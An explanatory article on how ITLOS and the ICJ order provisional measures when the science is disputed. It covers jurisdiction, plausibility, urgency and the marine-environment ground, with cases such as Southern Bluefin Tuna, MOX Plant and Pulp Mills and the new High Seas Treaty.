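# Provisional measures ordered by international tribunals under scientific uncertainty

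## What provisional measures are and who can order them

Provisional measures are binding orders that an international court or tribunal makes to protect rights or prevent harm until it decides the case. They are similar to interim injunctions in national law. They often require a state to stop an activity, such as drilling new oil wells in disputed waters, but they can also require two governments to share information or commission a study together. They do not settle who is right, which the judges decide later when they consider the merits, meaning the substance of the dispute.

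The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, usually takes about two years to give judgment on the merits, according to its *Jurisdiction* page. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, can take longer. Argentina sued Uruguay there in May 2006 over two pulp mills planned for the river that forms their border. The court's summary of its first order, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), gives the planned opening dates as August 2007 and June 2008. Argentina's lawyers argued that both dates would fall before any judgment, and the judgment did not come until April 2010. A ruling against a mill's location is worth much less once the mill has been running for two years.

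The usual argument for provisional measures is that a party should be able to trust that the subject of the dispute will not change so much before judgment that winning becomes pointless. The ITLOS judge Thomas Mensah makes this argument in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (2002), but he also notes that a court acting before it has heard the full case may stop a party from doing something it had every right to do, and that the party may suffer real loss in the meantime. Uruguay raised this objection in *Pulp Mills*, telling the ICJ that a suspension would very probably jeopardise both projects. Together they were the largest foreign investment in the country's history, and Uruguay expected them to bring in more than $350 million a year.

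Scientific uncertainty makes it harder to decide whether to order provisional measures. When a state has detained a foreign ship, the judges know that the ship will stay in port if they do nothing. When the dispute is about a fish stock or a discharge into the sea, the parties may disagree about whether there is any harm. The tribunal could then restrain a harmless activity or permit one that does lasting damage. If it waits for better evidence before ruling, it in effect permits the activity in the meantime.

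In 1999, Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS to stop Japan from catching extra tuna under a research programme. All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest recorded level, but they disagreed about whether the research catch would harm it further, and each side presented scientific evidence. In *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999), ITLOS ordered restraint, although it conceded that it could not conclusively assess that evidence.

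In international environmental law, the precautionary principle (which some states prefer to call an "approach") addresses scientific uncertainty. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not specify how much evidence of a threat is enough or which measure should follow. The treaty provisions that give ITLOS and the ICJ their power to order provisional measures do not mention it.

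### The tribunals and how a case reaches them

An international court can hear a case only if the states involved have agreed to its jurisdiction, either for that one dispute or in advance through a treaty.

The ICJ is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations and has fifteen judges. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that sets out its powers, only states can be parties to its cases, so a company or campaign group can neither sue nor be sued there. Two governments can refer an existing dispute to the court by special agreement. A state can also bring a case under a clause in another treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the court, as Argentina did under the 1975 agreement governing the River Uruguay. If both states have filed declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance, one can sue the other without further consent, within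 whatever limits the declarations set.

Consent works differently in the law of the sea. A state that joins the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which has about 170 parties, accepts that another party can take it to a binding procedure over most disputes about what the convention means or requires. However, a coastal state need not submit to litigation over its own fishery decisions in its exclusive economic zone (the waters out to 200 nautical miles), and any party may opt out, by declaration, for disputes over sea boundaries or military activities.

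Article 287 of the convention, in the text that the United Nations publishes, offers a choice of forum:

- ITLOS itself;
- the ICJ;
- an arbitral tribunal under Annex VII of the convention, which the parties set up for one case;
- a special arbitral tribunal under Annex VIII, for particular categories of dispute.

If both sides have chosen the same forum, the case goes there. If they have chosen different ones, it goes to an Annex VII tribunal, unless they agree otherwise. A state that has made no choice counts as having accepted Annex VII arbitration. The tuna dispute went to arbitration because Australia, Japan and New Zealand had made no choice when it broke out. Ireland's dispute with the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea also went to arbitration because the two states had not accepted the same procedure, as ITLOS recorded in *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United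 Kingdom)* (2001).

States can also ask ITLOS to form a special chamber, a smaller bench that hears a single dispute. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire agreed to do this in December 2014 to settle where their maritime boundary ran through an area in which Ghana had already drilled for oil. The chamber handled the whole case, including requests for provisional measures.

These bodies have some ways to get scientific help. In a technical dispute, a court or tribunal hearing an UNCLOS case may choose at least two experts to sit with it, without a vote, and the ICJ may commission an inquiry or an expert opinion from anyone it selects. But such help takes time to arrange, and tribunals have little time at the interim stage. During three days of hearings in the tuna case, the judges heard only one expert witness, called by Australia and New Zealand and cross-examined by Japan.

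### The wording of the two powers

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute allows the court to "indicate" provisional measures that "ought to be taken" to protect each side's rights, if it thinks the situation calls for them. The court then gives notice of the measures "suggested" to the parties and the UN Security Council. These words don't clearly express an obligation, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether states had to obey. The ICJ settled the question in 2001, when it held in the LaGrand case that its provisional measures are binding.

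Article 290(1) of UNCLOS is firmer and broader than Article 41 of the ICJ Statute. If a court or tribunal hearing a dispute believes that it has jurisdiction prima facie (on a first look), it may "prescribe" any provisional measures it considers "appropriate under the circumstances". The measures may preserve the parties' respective rights, as at the ICJ, or "prevent serious harm to the marine environment". Mensah reads this second purpose as independent of the first, so that a tribunal could act to protect the sea even with no evidence that any right of the applicant was at risk. Article 290(6) requires the parties to "comply promptly" with whatever the tribunal prescribes, which removes the doubt under Article 41 about whether provisional measures are binding.

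The available grounds depend on the treaty under which the dispute is brought, not on which court hears it. If two states had both chosen the ICJ for an UNCLOS dispute, the ICJ would also apply Article 290 and could order measures on the environmental ground. Pulp Mills concerned a river and a bilateral treaty, so Article 41 applied.

Under Article 290, a tribunal can order provisional measures only if a party requests them. The ITLOS Rules, however, allow the tribunal to prescribe measures different from those requested. Ivan Shearer, who sat as an additional judge in the tuna case, suggested that the convention might not authorise this. ITLOS has continued to do so, and in the MOX Plant case it rejected the suspension Ireland wanted and ordered a form of cooperation that neither side had proposed.

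### Why ITLOS rules in cases that another tribunal will decide

An Annex VII tribunal does not yet exist when a state starts a case. It cannot issue an urgent order until the parties have appointed the arbitrators, and a respondent could finish the disputed work before then.

Article 290(5) covers the period before an arbitral tribunal is in place. The applicant first asks the other side for the measures it wants. If the two governments can't agree within two weeks on a court to hear that request, the applicant may take it to ITLOS. Requests about mining and similar activities on the international seabed go to a specialised chamber of ITLOS instead. ITLOS may prescribe measures if it considers that the future arbitral tribunal would, on a first look, have jurisdiction, and "that the urgency of the situation so requires". Once the arbitrators are in place, they may modify, revoke or affirm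 the measures.

The tuna case followed this sequence at nearly the fastest possible pace. Australia and New Zealand began the arbitration on 15 July 1999, and in the same papers asked Japan to accept interim restraints or let ITLOS consider them at once. They filed their request with ITLOS on 30 July, as soon as the two-week period ended. Japan answered on 9 August, the hearings ran from 18 to 20 August, and ITLOS issued its order on 27 August.

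Mensah, who presided over that case, points out that this arrangement is odd. Courts routinely make interim orders in their own cases, but here a court makes one in another tribunal's case, against a state that never chose it as the forum for the dispute. The state consented only in a looser sense, by joining a convention that contains Article 290(5). ITLOS now usually deals with provisional measures this way. *Arbitration in the Law of the Sea*, a set of University of Basel lecture slides from February 2024, counts nine ITLOS cases under Article 290(5) and three under Article 290(1).

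It is not entirely clear how long such an order lasts. Mensah wrote that measures under Article 290(5) run only until the parties have constituted the arbitral tribunal, and concluded that ITLOS should ask whether harm might occur before then. But in the tuna order ITLOS prescribed measures "pending a decision of the arbitral tribunal", and it did the same in the MOX Plant case (ITLOS 2001). Under that wording, the measures stay in force after the arbitral tribunal is constituted, unless the arbitrators change them. The two positions are compatible if the risk of harm before the arbitral tribunal is constituted determines whether ITLOS may order measures, and the wording of the order determines how long they last. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the arbitrators would have no measures left to revoke or affirm.

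### Five cases and how long each order took

ITLOS tries to finish urgent proceedings quickly, generally within thirty days, as it did in the tuna and MOX Plant cases. It took slightly longer in 2003, when Malaysia tried to halt Singapore's land reclamation in the Johor Strait, according to the dates in its case record, *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor*. The special chamber in the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire case, whose order ITLOS summarised in *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015), took nearly twice as long, and the ICJ took longer still in Pulp Mills.

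Those figures run from the request to the order. Under Article 290(5), an applicant also has to wait before making the request. Counted from the start of the arbitration, the total was 43 days for tuna, 39 for MOX and 96 for Johor. Johor took longer because Malaysia began the arbitration on 4 July but did not make its request to ITLOS until 5 September.

The last row of the table covers only Argentina's request. The ICJ also refused a later request by Uruguay in the same case.

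| Case | Activity in dispute | Main request | Outcome | Request to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Bluefin Tuna (ITLOS, Art. 290(5)) | Japan's experimental fishing on a depleted stock | End the experimental fishing and hold Japan to its last agreed quota | Catch limits for all three states; experimental catches had to fit within quota unless the others agreed | 30 July to 27 August 1999: 28 days |
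| MOX Plant (ITLOS, Art. 290(5)) | Start-up of a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea | Suspend the plant's authorisation or prevent its start-up; stop related shipments | No suspension; both states had to consult, exchange information and monitor risks | 9 November to 3 December 2001: 24 days |
| Land Reclamation, Johor Strait (ITLOS, Art. 290(5)) | Singapore's land reclamation near Malaysian waters | Suspend the works | No general suspension; both states had to set up an independent expert study | 5 September to 8 October 2003: 33 days |
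| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire (ITLOS special chamber, Art. 290(1)) | Ghana's offshore oil operations in a disputed area | Suspend all oil exploration and exploitation there | No new drilling; work on existing wells could continue under strict monitoring | 27 February to 25 April 2015: 57 days |
| Pulp Mills (ICJ, Art. 41) | Construction of two pulp mills in Uruguay | Suspend the authorisations and the building work | Refused | 4 May to 13 July 2006: 70 days |

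## The tests a request must pass

A state that requests provisional measures must pass all five tests: prima facie jurisdiction, plausible rights, a link between those rights and the measures requested, a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice, and urgency. Neither Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute nor Article 290 of UNCLOS lists all five, and judges developed most of them case by case. One judge's opinion, attached to an order of the ICJ (2024) in Mexico v. Ecuador, traces this development back to the court's 1951 Anglo-Iranian Oil order. The opinion treats the last two tests as one, as ITLOS now does. Under UNCLOS, serious harm to the marine environment can take the place of prejudice to the applicant's rights.

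### Prima facie jurisdiction

The applicant must point to a treaty provision that seems to give the court power over the dispute. ITLOS still words this test as it did in its first provisional measures order, in the M/V Saiga (No. 2) case of 1998. The tribunal need not finally satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction, but the provisions the applicant invokes must appear to provide a basis for it.

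This is a low bar, as Japan found in the tuna case. It argued that the dispute was scientific rather than legal, and that in any event it arose under a separate 1993 treaty on southern bluefin tuna, which had its own procedure for settling disputes. ITLOS answered that the parties also disagreed about points of law, and that a second treaty on the same fish did not stop Australia and New Zealand from relying on UNCLOS. Japan also invoked Article 281, under which states that have agreed on their own peaceful means of settlement must try those first. ITLOS replied that a state need not carry on once it "concludes that the possibilities of settlement have been exhausted". In practice the applicant makes that judgment itself, and Australia and New Zealand had said that the talks were over. (The arbitrators later disagreed with ITLOS about jurisdiction and ended the case.)

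In the MOX Plant case, the United Kingdom objected that other procedures took priority under Article 282 of UNCLOS. That article applies when the parties have agreed to submit UNCLOS disputes to another procedure that leads to a binding decision. The United Kingdom cited the European Community treaties and a convention on the north-east Atlantic, under which Ireland had already begun a separate arbitration. ITLOS held that the procedures in those treaties covered only disputes about the treaties themselves. Even if the treaties contained the same obligations as UNCLOS, each obligation had a "separate existence", and the same words could mean different things in different treaties.

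The United Kingdom's other objection rested on Article 283, which requires the parties to exchange views about how to settle their dispute. It said that the two governments' letters did not amount to such an exchange. ITLOS answered much as it had in the tuna case, and in the Johor Strait case it again declined to require the parties to exhaust negotiations first.

The test has not become much stricter since. In 2023 Mexico detained a Luxembourg-flagged dredger in the port of Tampico, and Luxembourg invoked eleven articles of UNCLOS against it. In *The "Zheng He" Case* (2024), ITLOS said that one article was enough and chose Article 131, which entitles ships from landlocked states to equal treatment in ports. Mexico had left most of Luxembourg's diplomatic notes unanswered and had pointed only to remedies in Mexican courts. ITLOS thought that Luxembourg could reasonably conclude that agreement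 was impossible. It postponed deciding whether anyone had to exhaust those remedies first.

The ICJ applies a stricter test for jurisdiction, which *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, dates to Georgia v. Russia in 2008. After that case, an applicant had to supply a basis for jurisdiction and could no longer rely on a rebuttable presumption. The article links the stricter approach to the LaGrand judgment, since an error about jurisdiction matters more when the resulting order is binding.

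A request fails at this stage if the respondent state has plainly not consented to the court's jurisdiction. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of breaching the Genocide Convention, but the Emirates had joined that treaty with a reservation excluding the ICJ's jurisdiction. In May 2025 the court rejected Sudan's request for measures and removed the case from its list.

### Plausible rights

The tuna and MOX orders contain no separate test of whether the applicant's rights exist. The ICJ introduced one in 2009, in Belgium v. Senegal. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, under the UN Convention against Torture. The court said it would order measures only if the rights asserted were at least plausible. Belgium met this test because its claim rested on a possible reading of the convention, but the court ordered no measures because Senegal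 promised not to let Habré leave while the case was pending.

The special chamber in Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire brought the plausibility test into the law of the sea in April 2015. ITLOS applied it four months later in the Enrica Lexie case, between Italy and India, and has kept it since. The test has the sensible purpose of preventing a state with no real case from freezing another state's activities for months or years.

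ITLOS does not require much evidence to find a right plausible. In the Zheng He case, Luxembourg said that Mexico's seizure of the ship was unprecedented and therefore discriminatory. On the last day of the hearing, Mexico produced a document listing 77 customs proceedings since 2012 against vessels from at least ten countries. Of these, 26 had ended in confiscation, though none of the confiscated vessels was a dredger. ITLOS noted that the evidence conflicted and that the parties had not had enough opportunity to present everything. It found the right to equal treatment plausible without deciding whose account was better.

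The parties argued directly about the standard in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), one of the first two contentious cases before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. The applicant, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), holds a contract to explore for minerals on the deep seabed. The International Seabed Authority, which administers mining beyond national waters, had opened an inquiry into whether NORI was complying with its contract. NORI said the inquiry denied it due process.

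The authority argued that NORI had to offer "some colourable evidence" that a violation had occurred or might occur, and that showing the right existed was not enough. NORI replied that this rule would turn provisional measures hearings into "dress rehearsals for the merits". The chamber found the right to due process plausible, noting that the authority did not contest it and that the authority's own council had required due process. The chamber did not decide whether a breach was plausible.

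ICJ practice does support the authority's position. In Ukraine v. Russia (2017), the ICJ refused measures under a treaty against financing terrorism because Ukraine had not produced enough evidence of the funders' intention or knowledge, which are elements of the alleged breach. Critics say the plausibility test has thus become an early look at the merits, based on thin evidence and a few days of argument. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) argues that the test's content and scope are unclear. It notes that the ICJ seemed to suggest that genocide claims against Myanmar and Israel were plausible, although specific intent is the essence of that crime.

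The usual reply is that the test concerns the right, not the accusation. Joan Donoghue, the ICJ's president when it made its January 2024 order on Gaza, gave this answer in a BBC interview. The Critic reports that she said the court had not decided that the claim was plausible. Her answer describes the ITLOS cases well, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2017 order.

The difference matters when the science is in dispute. If plausibility concerns only the right, a state can pass the test by showing, for example, that its neighbour owes it an environmental assessment, and the judges consider the scientific evidence only when they assess risk. If the test also covers the breach, the applicant may need persuasive scientific evidence before the judges assess risk.

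The ICJ has also started to use plausibility as a shortcut. Equatorial Guinea asked it to stop France from selling a building on the avenue Foch in Paris that French courts had confiscated. The court refused in September 2025 by thirteen votes to two, and according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), it considered only whether the asserted right was plausible. A post listed on EJIL: Talk!'s *Provisional Measures* page calls this "skipping steps". A year earlier, in the Mexico v. Ecuador opinion, the judge had argued that although the conditions are cumulative, finding one of them missing is not always enough. The shortcut saves time, but it lets the court call a state's asserted right implausible before deciding whether it has any power to hear the case.

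### The link between rights and measures

The measures must protect the rights at stake in the main case. Guinea-Bissau failed on this point at the ICJ in 1990. Its case against Senegal concerned the validity of an arbitral award about their sea boundary, but it asked the court to stop both countries' activities in the disputed waters. The court refused because it would rule only on the award's validity, not on who owned the waters.

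The test rarely causes difficulty at ITLOS. The Seabed Disputes Chamber dealt with it in one sentence in 2026. Applicants can usually satisfy it by drafting the main claim with the interim request in mind. Ireland, for instance, asked the arbitrators to keep the MOX plant from operating until the United Kingdom had properly assessed the plant's effects, and asked ITLOS to keep it from operating in the meantime.

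### A real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice

This wording entered ITLOS practice in 2010 with the M/V Louisa case. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines asked the tribunal to order Spain to release a ship, and the tribunal refused because it did not find "a real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice to the parties' rights (order, para. 72). The Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire chamber adopted the formula in 2015, and ITLOS has since repeated it in orders up to 2026. The ICJ opinion in Mexico v. Ecuador describes the ICJ's test in almost the same words.

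The 2024 and 2026 orders define urgency as the existence of such a risk before the final decision, so the last two tests have in effect merged. ITLOS requires urgency under both Article 290(1) and Article 290(5), although only Article 290(5) mentions it.

None of these orders quantifies the risk. The MOX order required that harmful action be "likely", while the newer formula requires a real risk that prejudice "may" result. Read literally, the newer wording is easier to satisfy when scientists disagree about how probable the harm is, though neither the 2024 nor the 2026 order addresses the difference. ITLOS had found urgency in the tuna case without settling the scientific dispute, and some judges and parties have used precaution to justify such findings.

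Prejudice is irreparable if neither a later judgment nor compensation could undo it. The Seabed Authority argued that NORI could lose only revenue, which money can replace. The chamber disagreed, because a company that has missed its chance to take part in a decision cannot ordinarily get that chance back. The timing also helped NORI, whose contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, four days after the order.

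Respondents often try to defeat a request by promising not to take the harmful action, or to take it carefully. Mexico succeeded with this approach in the Zheng He case. Luxembourg feared that the ship would deteriorate, that its crew would suffer and that Mexico would take ownership of it. Mexico answered that it was allowing maintenance, that the crew could come and go, and that pending court proceedings prevented it from collecting the fine or transferring the ship. It also offered periodic reports on the crew and the ship. ITLOS found no urgency "at present" and placed Mexico's assurances on record.

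An undertaking (a promise that the tribunal places on record) seems to work best when it addresses the specific harm alleged and lasts as long as the risk does. In the tuna case, Japan undertook to end that year's experimental fishing by 31 August 1999, four days after the order, but the promise was too short because it did not cover the programme's two remaining annual rounds. The Seabed Authority's assurances in 2026 were too vague. ITLOS noted that they remained in general terms, that the authority had not answered NORI's request for clarification, and that some deadlines had not changed.

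### How soon the harm must threaten

When ITLOS acts in place of future arbitrators under Article 290(5), it has to decide how far ahead to look. In paragraph 64 of the MOX order, it took a narrow view and required harmful action to be likely "before the constitution of the Annex VII arbitral tribunal". The plant was due to start up around 20 December 2001, 17 days after the order. Ireland called this a nearly irreversible step, while the United Kingdom said it could be reversed, with some technical and financial difficulty. ITLOS found no urgency "in the short period" before the arbitrators were in place. It did not explain whether it doubted that harm would occur at all or only that it would occur so soon.

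The narrow view was awkward to apply in the Johor Strait case because ITLOS issued its order on 8 October 2003 and the arbitral tribunal was due to be in place by 9 October. If applied strictly, the MOX wording would have required Malaysia to show that harm was likely within a day.

In paragraphs 67 to 69 of the Johor order, ITLOS said that nothing in Article 290 confined its measures to the period before the arbitral tribunal was constituted, and that this period was not necessarily decisive for urgency. The judges should consider how long it would be before the arbitrators could modify, revoke or affirm the measures, which could continue after that. This goes further than Mensah's reading, which covered only the period before the tribunal was constituted. It is also more realistic, since newly appointed arbitrators still need time to adopt procedures and hear the parties. By 2019, in a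 case about three Ukrainian naval vessels that Russia had seized, ITLOS was considering the risk until the arbitral tribunal was both constituted and functioning.

Even this longer period may last only a few months. Under Article 290(1) the period runs until the final decision, which usually comes much later. A request concerning a pollutant that builds up slowly could therefore meet the urgency test under Article 290(1) but fail it under Article 290(5) on the same scientific evidence.

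Harm could also occur while the judges are considering the request. Article 90(4) of the ITLOS Rules allows the president to ask the parties to avoid anything that would stop a later order from having its proper effect. The president of the Seabed Disputes Chamber did so on 29 June 2026, three days before the hearing in NORI's case. The Seabed Authority objected to the breadth of the president's request, but its lawyers advised the commission handling NORI's application for a contract extension to suspend that work at once.

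### Ordering something other than what the applicant wanted

Article 89(5) of the ITLOS Rules allows the tribunal to depart from an applicant's request, and Article 75(2) of the ICJ Rules gives the Court the same power. An applicant that passes the tests may therefore get less than it asked for, or be bound by the order too.

Respondents can use the rule. Japan asked ITLOS to reject the tuna request or, if it ordered anything, to send Australia and New Zealand back to negotiations for six months and refer any remaining disagreements to a panel of independent scientists. ITLOS called for new negotiations, but without the deadline or the panel. Its catch limits also bound Australia and New Zealand, which had brought the case.

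In 2026 NORI asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the authority's inquiry. The chamber unanimously ordered the authority to respect due process and to give NORI the information it needed to answer the inquiry's questions. Hong (2026) points out in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the order preserved the authority's supervisory role while regulating how it conducted the inquiry.

The MOX order is harder to reconcile with the tests. ITLOS found no urgency in Ireland's request, but relied on Article 89(5) to order cooperation without saying that cooperation was urgent. Perhaps a lighter measure needs less urgency, since it burdens the respondent less if the applicant turns out to be wrong. But ITLOS did not give this reason, and a tribunal that applied it too freely could impose mild duties in almost any case.

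The Zheng He case suggests that ITLOS will not order cooperation every time a party requests it. In its final submissions, Luxembourg dropped a demand to carry out investigations in Mexico without restriction and asked instead for an order that the two countries cooperate, consult without delay and exchange information, in language close to that of the MOX order. ITLOS found no urgency and prescribed no measures. One possible explanation is that Ireland, in the MOX case, could rely on a duty to cooperate in preventing marine pollution, which ITLOS had called a fundamental principle and a source of rights it could protect, whereas Luxembourg's dispute was about a ship in port and a customs fine.

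## Serious harm to the marine environment as a separate ground

Article 290(1) of UNCLOS covers serious harm to the marine environment as well as the parties' rights, so an applicant can in principle rely on environmental harm alone, which Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute does not allow.

In the 1973 ICJ proceedings on French nuclear tests in the Pacific, Australia complained of radioactive fallout on its own territory. It also argued that the tests infringed the freedom of the high seas and every state's right to be free of atmospheric testing. The court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory, but said that the circumstances did not seem to require measures for the other rights, so the order did not cover fallout that landed only in the ocean.

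The ICJ can still protect nature indirectly. In 2011 it allowed Costa Rica to send environmental staff into a wetland that Nicaragua also claimed, to prevent irreparable damage there. But Costa Rica first had to show a plausible claim to the land, whereas a tribunal applying Article 290(1) could protect a stretch of ocean that belongs to nobody.

### Whether the applicant must suffer the harm

Article 290(1) does not require the environmental harm to fall on the applicant. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* (2010), from the M/V Louisa case, the ITLOS judge Rüdiger Wolfrum said that the environmental ground has no direct link to the parties' interests. In his view, it makes ITLOS serve "the community of States" as well as the parties. He saw this as part of a wider change in international law, from rules that only coordinate what states do to a system that also protects common values.

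But Wolfrum also described provisional measures as an infringement of the respondent's sovereign rights, which only its consent to jurisdiction can justify. A tribunal can therefore consider the common interest only if one state is already suing another under the convention, and no official can request measures on behalf of the marine environment.

A government worried about pollution in a distant ocean would thus have to show that it could sue over it. A non-binding advisory opinion from 2011 offers some support. In it, the Seabed Disputes Chamber said that each party to UNCLOS "may" be entitled to claim compensation for environmental damage to the high seas or the international seabed, because states owe the duty to preserve those areas to everyone (an *erga omnes* duty). The tuna case did not test the point, since Australia and New Zealand fished the same stock as Japan and claimed that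 Japan had violated their own rights.

Scholars disagree about whether disputes over duties owed to all should go to litigation. Cruz Carrillo (2025), in *The Implementation and Compliance Committee of the ABBNJ*, cites Millicent McCreath's view that letting any party sue over such duties may improve compliance. He also cites work by Eirini-Erasmia Fasia and by Natalie Klein and Kate Parlett suggesting that these disputes belong with compliance bodies, like those in many environmental treaties. These bodies usually offer advice and assistance. Over several years, this may work better than litigation, but it is of little use against a harmful activity that starts next month.

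The ICJ has itself narrowed the gap. In January 2020 it ordered measures against Myanmar at the request of The Gambia, which had suffered no injury, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others' compliance. If a state can have a right to another state's compliance, a court that can only protect rights can also protect common interests. The environmental ground is still simpler to use, since the applicant need not identify any right that the harm would damage.

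It is unclear whether or how the plausibility and link tests apply when a request rests only on harm to the marine environment. Both tests concern rights, so they fit such a request badly, and none of the ITLOS orders discussed here explains how to adapt them. A respondent could fairly object that, without these tests, a state with a hopeless claim might halt a project by pointing to the risk to the sea. The tribunal's main safeguard against this is its discretion, because it may prescribe only measures that it considers appropriate under the circumstances.

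### What counts as serious harm

UNCLOS does not define "serious harm". Article 1 defines pollution by its harmful effects, such as damage to marine life or hazards to human health, so "serious" presumably means something worse than ordinary pollution. The International Seabed Authority's exploration regulations define serious harm to the marine environment as a significant adverse change, judged under the authority's own rules and internationally recognised standards. That definition covers only seabed activities, and "significant" is little more precise than "serious".

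The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement lets a tribunal order provisional measures "to prevent damage to the stocks in question", while the corresponding ground in Article 290 of UNCLOS is to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment". The Agreement's negotiators knew Article 290 and chose a lower threshold, which suggests that minor or doubtful damage falls short of Article 290.

Serious harm need not be irreparable, and in this respect the environmental ground is easier to satisfy than the rights ground. For example, if a coast would recover from an oil spill in ten years, the harm might well be serious, but a respondent could argue that it was not irreparable.

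The tuna case raised the preliminary question of whether fishing harms the "marine environment" at all. UNCLOS deals with fisheries mainly in its parts on the exclusive economic zone and the high seas, and with environmental protection in Part XII, where most of the articles are about pollution. Japan's research vessels were taking fish from the sea, not polluting it. ITLOS answered the question in a single sentence in paragraph 70 of its order, stating that conserving living resources "is an element in the protection and preservation of the marine environment".

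ITLOS cited no authority for that sentence, but the reading is sound. Article 194(5), in Part XII, already requires states to protect fragile ecosystems and the habitats of depleted or endangered species, and it would be odd to protect a species' habitat but not the species itself. The reading has a large practical effect because a dispute about catches can now also be a dispute about environmental harm. ITLOS went further in its 2024 advisory opinion on climate change, where it treated greenhouse gas emissions as pollution of the marine environment. An activity far inland could therefore fall within the environmental ground if an applicant could connect it to serious harm at sea.

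In paragraphs 71 to 80 of the tuna order, ITLOS based its finding of seriousness on the depleted condition of the stock, which all three countries accepted as a cause for "serious biological concern". It did not decide how much damage the extra fishing would do. This approach helps an applicant when the resource is already in a bad state, because even a little more pressure on it can look dangerous. It helps much less against a new activity in healthy waters, where the harm itself is in dispute.

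### Whether the environmental ground has supported an order alone

None of the ITLOS orders discussed here rests on the environmental ground alone. In the tuna case, ITLOS found measures necessary "to preserve the rights of the parties and to avert further deterioration" of the stock, so it relied on both grounds. In the MOX case, it relied on rights arising from the duty to cooperate. In the Johor Strait case, it told Singapore to avoid both irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights and serious harm to the marine environment.

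The M/V Louisa case comes closest to a direct test, because ITLOS considered the two grounds one after the other. Spain had held the ship in El Puerto de Santa María since 2006 in a criminal case about damage to Spain's historical heritage and the possession of weapons. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the ship's flag state, argued among other things that leaving it in dock for much longer was "a definite threat to the environment".

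Spain denied any imminent threat. It said that the port authorities were continuously monitoring the ship, especially the fuel still on board and the oil in its pipes, and that the maritime authority in Cádiz had an up-to-date plan for environmental accidents. In *The M/V "Louisa" Case* (2010), ITLOS recalled that Article 192 obliges states to protect the marine environment, said that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to it, and placed Spain's assurances on record. It then declined to prescribe any measures, by 17 votes to 4. Wolfrum also opposed measures, but he voted against the order because he thought ITLOS lacked even prima facie jurisdiction. (ITLOS itself concluded in 2013 that it had no jurisdiction over the case.)

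ITLOS expressly found no real and imminent risk to the parties' rights, but it made no finding about risk to the environment. It went straight from the two sides' arguments to its advice and Spain's assurances. It probably thought the assurances were enough. The advice was worded with "should" and appears in the reasoning, not among the tribunal's formal decisions, so the duty in Article 290(6) to comply promptly with prescribed measures did not cover it.

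The facts were also a poor test of the environmental ground. Saint Vincent wanted the ship and the seized property returned and its costs paid. If the fuel had been the main worry, Spain could have pumped it out and kept the ship. The ship had been in dock for more than four years, which made it hard to call the threat imminent, although an ageing ship can become more dangerous over time.

Côte d'Ivoire had a more natural environmental case in 2015, since Ghana's offshore oil work carried an obvious risk of pollution. According to the summary published by ITLOS, the special chamber began by noting both purposes of Article 290(1). In paragraphs 64 to 68 of the order, it found that Côte d'Ivoire had not produced enough evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm, but added that the risk of such harm was of great concern. The halt to new drilling therefore rested on Côte d'Ivoire's claimed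 rights over the seabed.

But the chamber also ordered Ghana to monitor its activities in the disputed area strictly and continuously to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. It required both states to take all necessary steps to prevent such harm, and to cooperate in doing so. The chamber prescribed these measures after finding insufficient evidence of imminent environmental harm.

In this order, Côte d'Ivoire met the test for its rights and also obtained binding environmental measures, despite weak evidence of environmental harm. In the Louisa order, Saint Vincent failed the test for its rights and obtained only advice. These are only two cases, and Spain's assurances may explain part of the difference. But the comparison suggests that a state seeking to protect the marine environment would be wise to claim a right of its own as well, even though Article 290(1) does not require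 one.

### New disputes under the high-seas biodiversity agreement

That strategy is harder to follow when the harm occurs far from any coast and affects no state in particular. More disputes of this kind may now arise under the 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, known as the BBNJ Agreement or the High Seas Treaty, which entered into force on 17 January 2026. The United Nations lists its four main subjects as marine genetic resources, protected areas and similar measures, environmental impact assessments, and help for countries with less marine science and technology. The agreement had 100 parties by 23 September 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), after Germany, Canada, Australia and three other states ratified it in the same week.

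Article 60 of the BBNJ Agreement sends disputes about the agreement to the procedures in Part XV of UNCLOS, which include Article 290 on provisional measures. The agreement has no separate rule on such measures. A tribunal hearing a BBNJ dispute can therefore order them to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and ITLOS can do so while the parties are still setting up an arbitral tribunal. A state's existing choice of forum under UNCLOS also carries over, unless it chooses differently for this agreement.

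States outside UNCLOS may also join the BBNJ Agreement. Slides from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, JIIA (2023), record that these states opposed the "application" of Part XV during the negotiations and that negotiators revised the draft to address their concerns. For disputes involving such a state, the final text treats Part XV as if it were repeated in the BBNJ Agreement. The state can thus accept the procedures without accepting UNCLOS as a whole, but it can still face provisional measures. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement lets a state outside UNCLOS declare that ITLOS may not prescribe measures under Article 290(5) without its agreement, but the BBNJ Agreement has no such opt-out.

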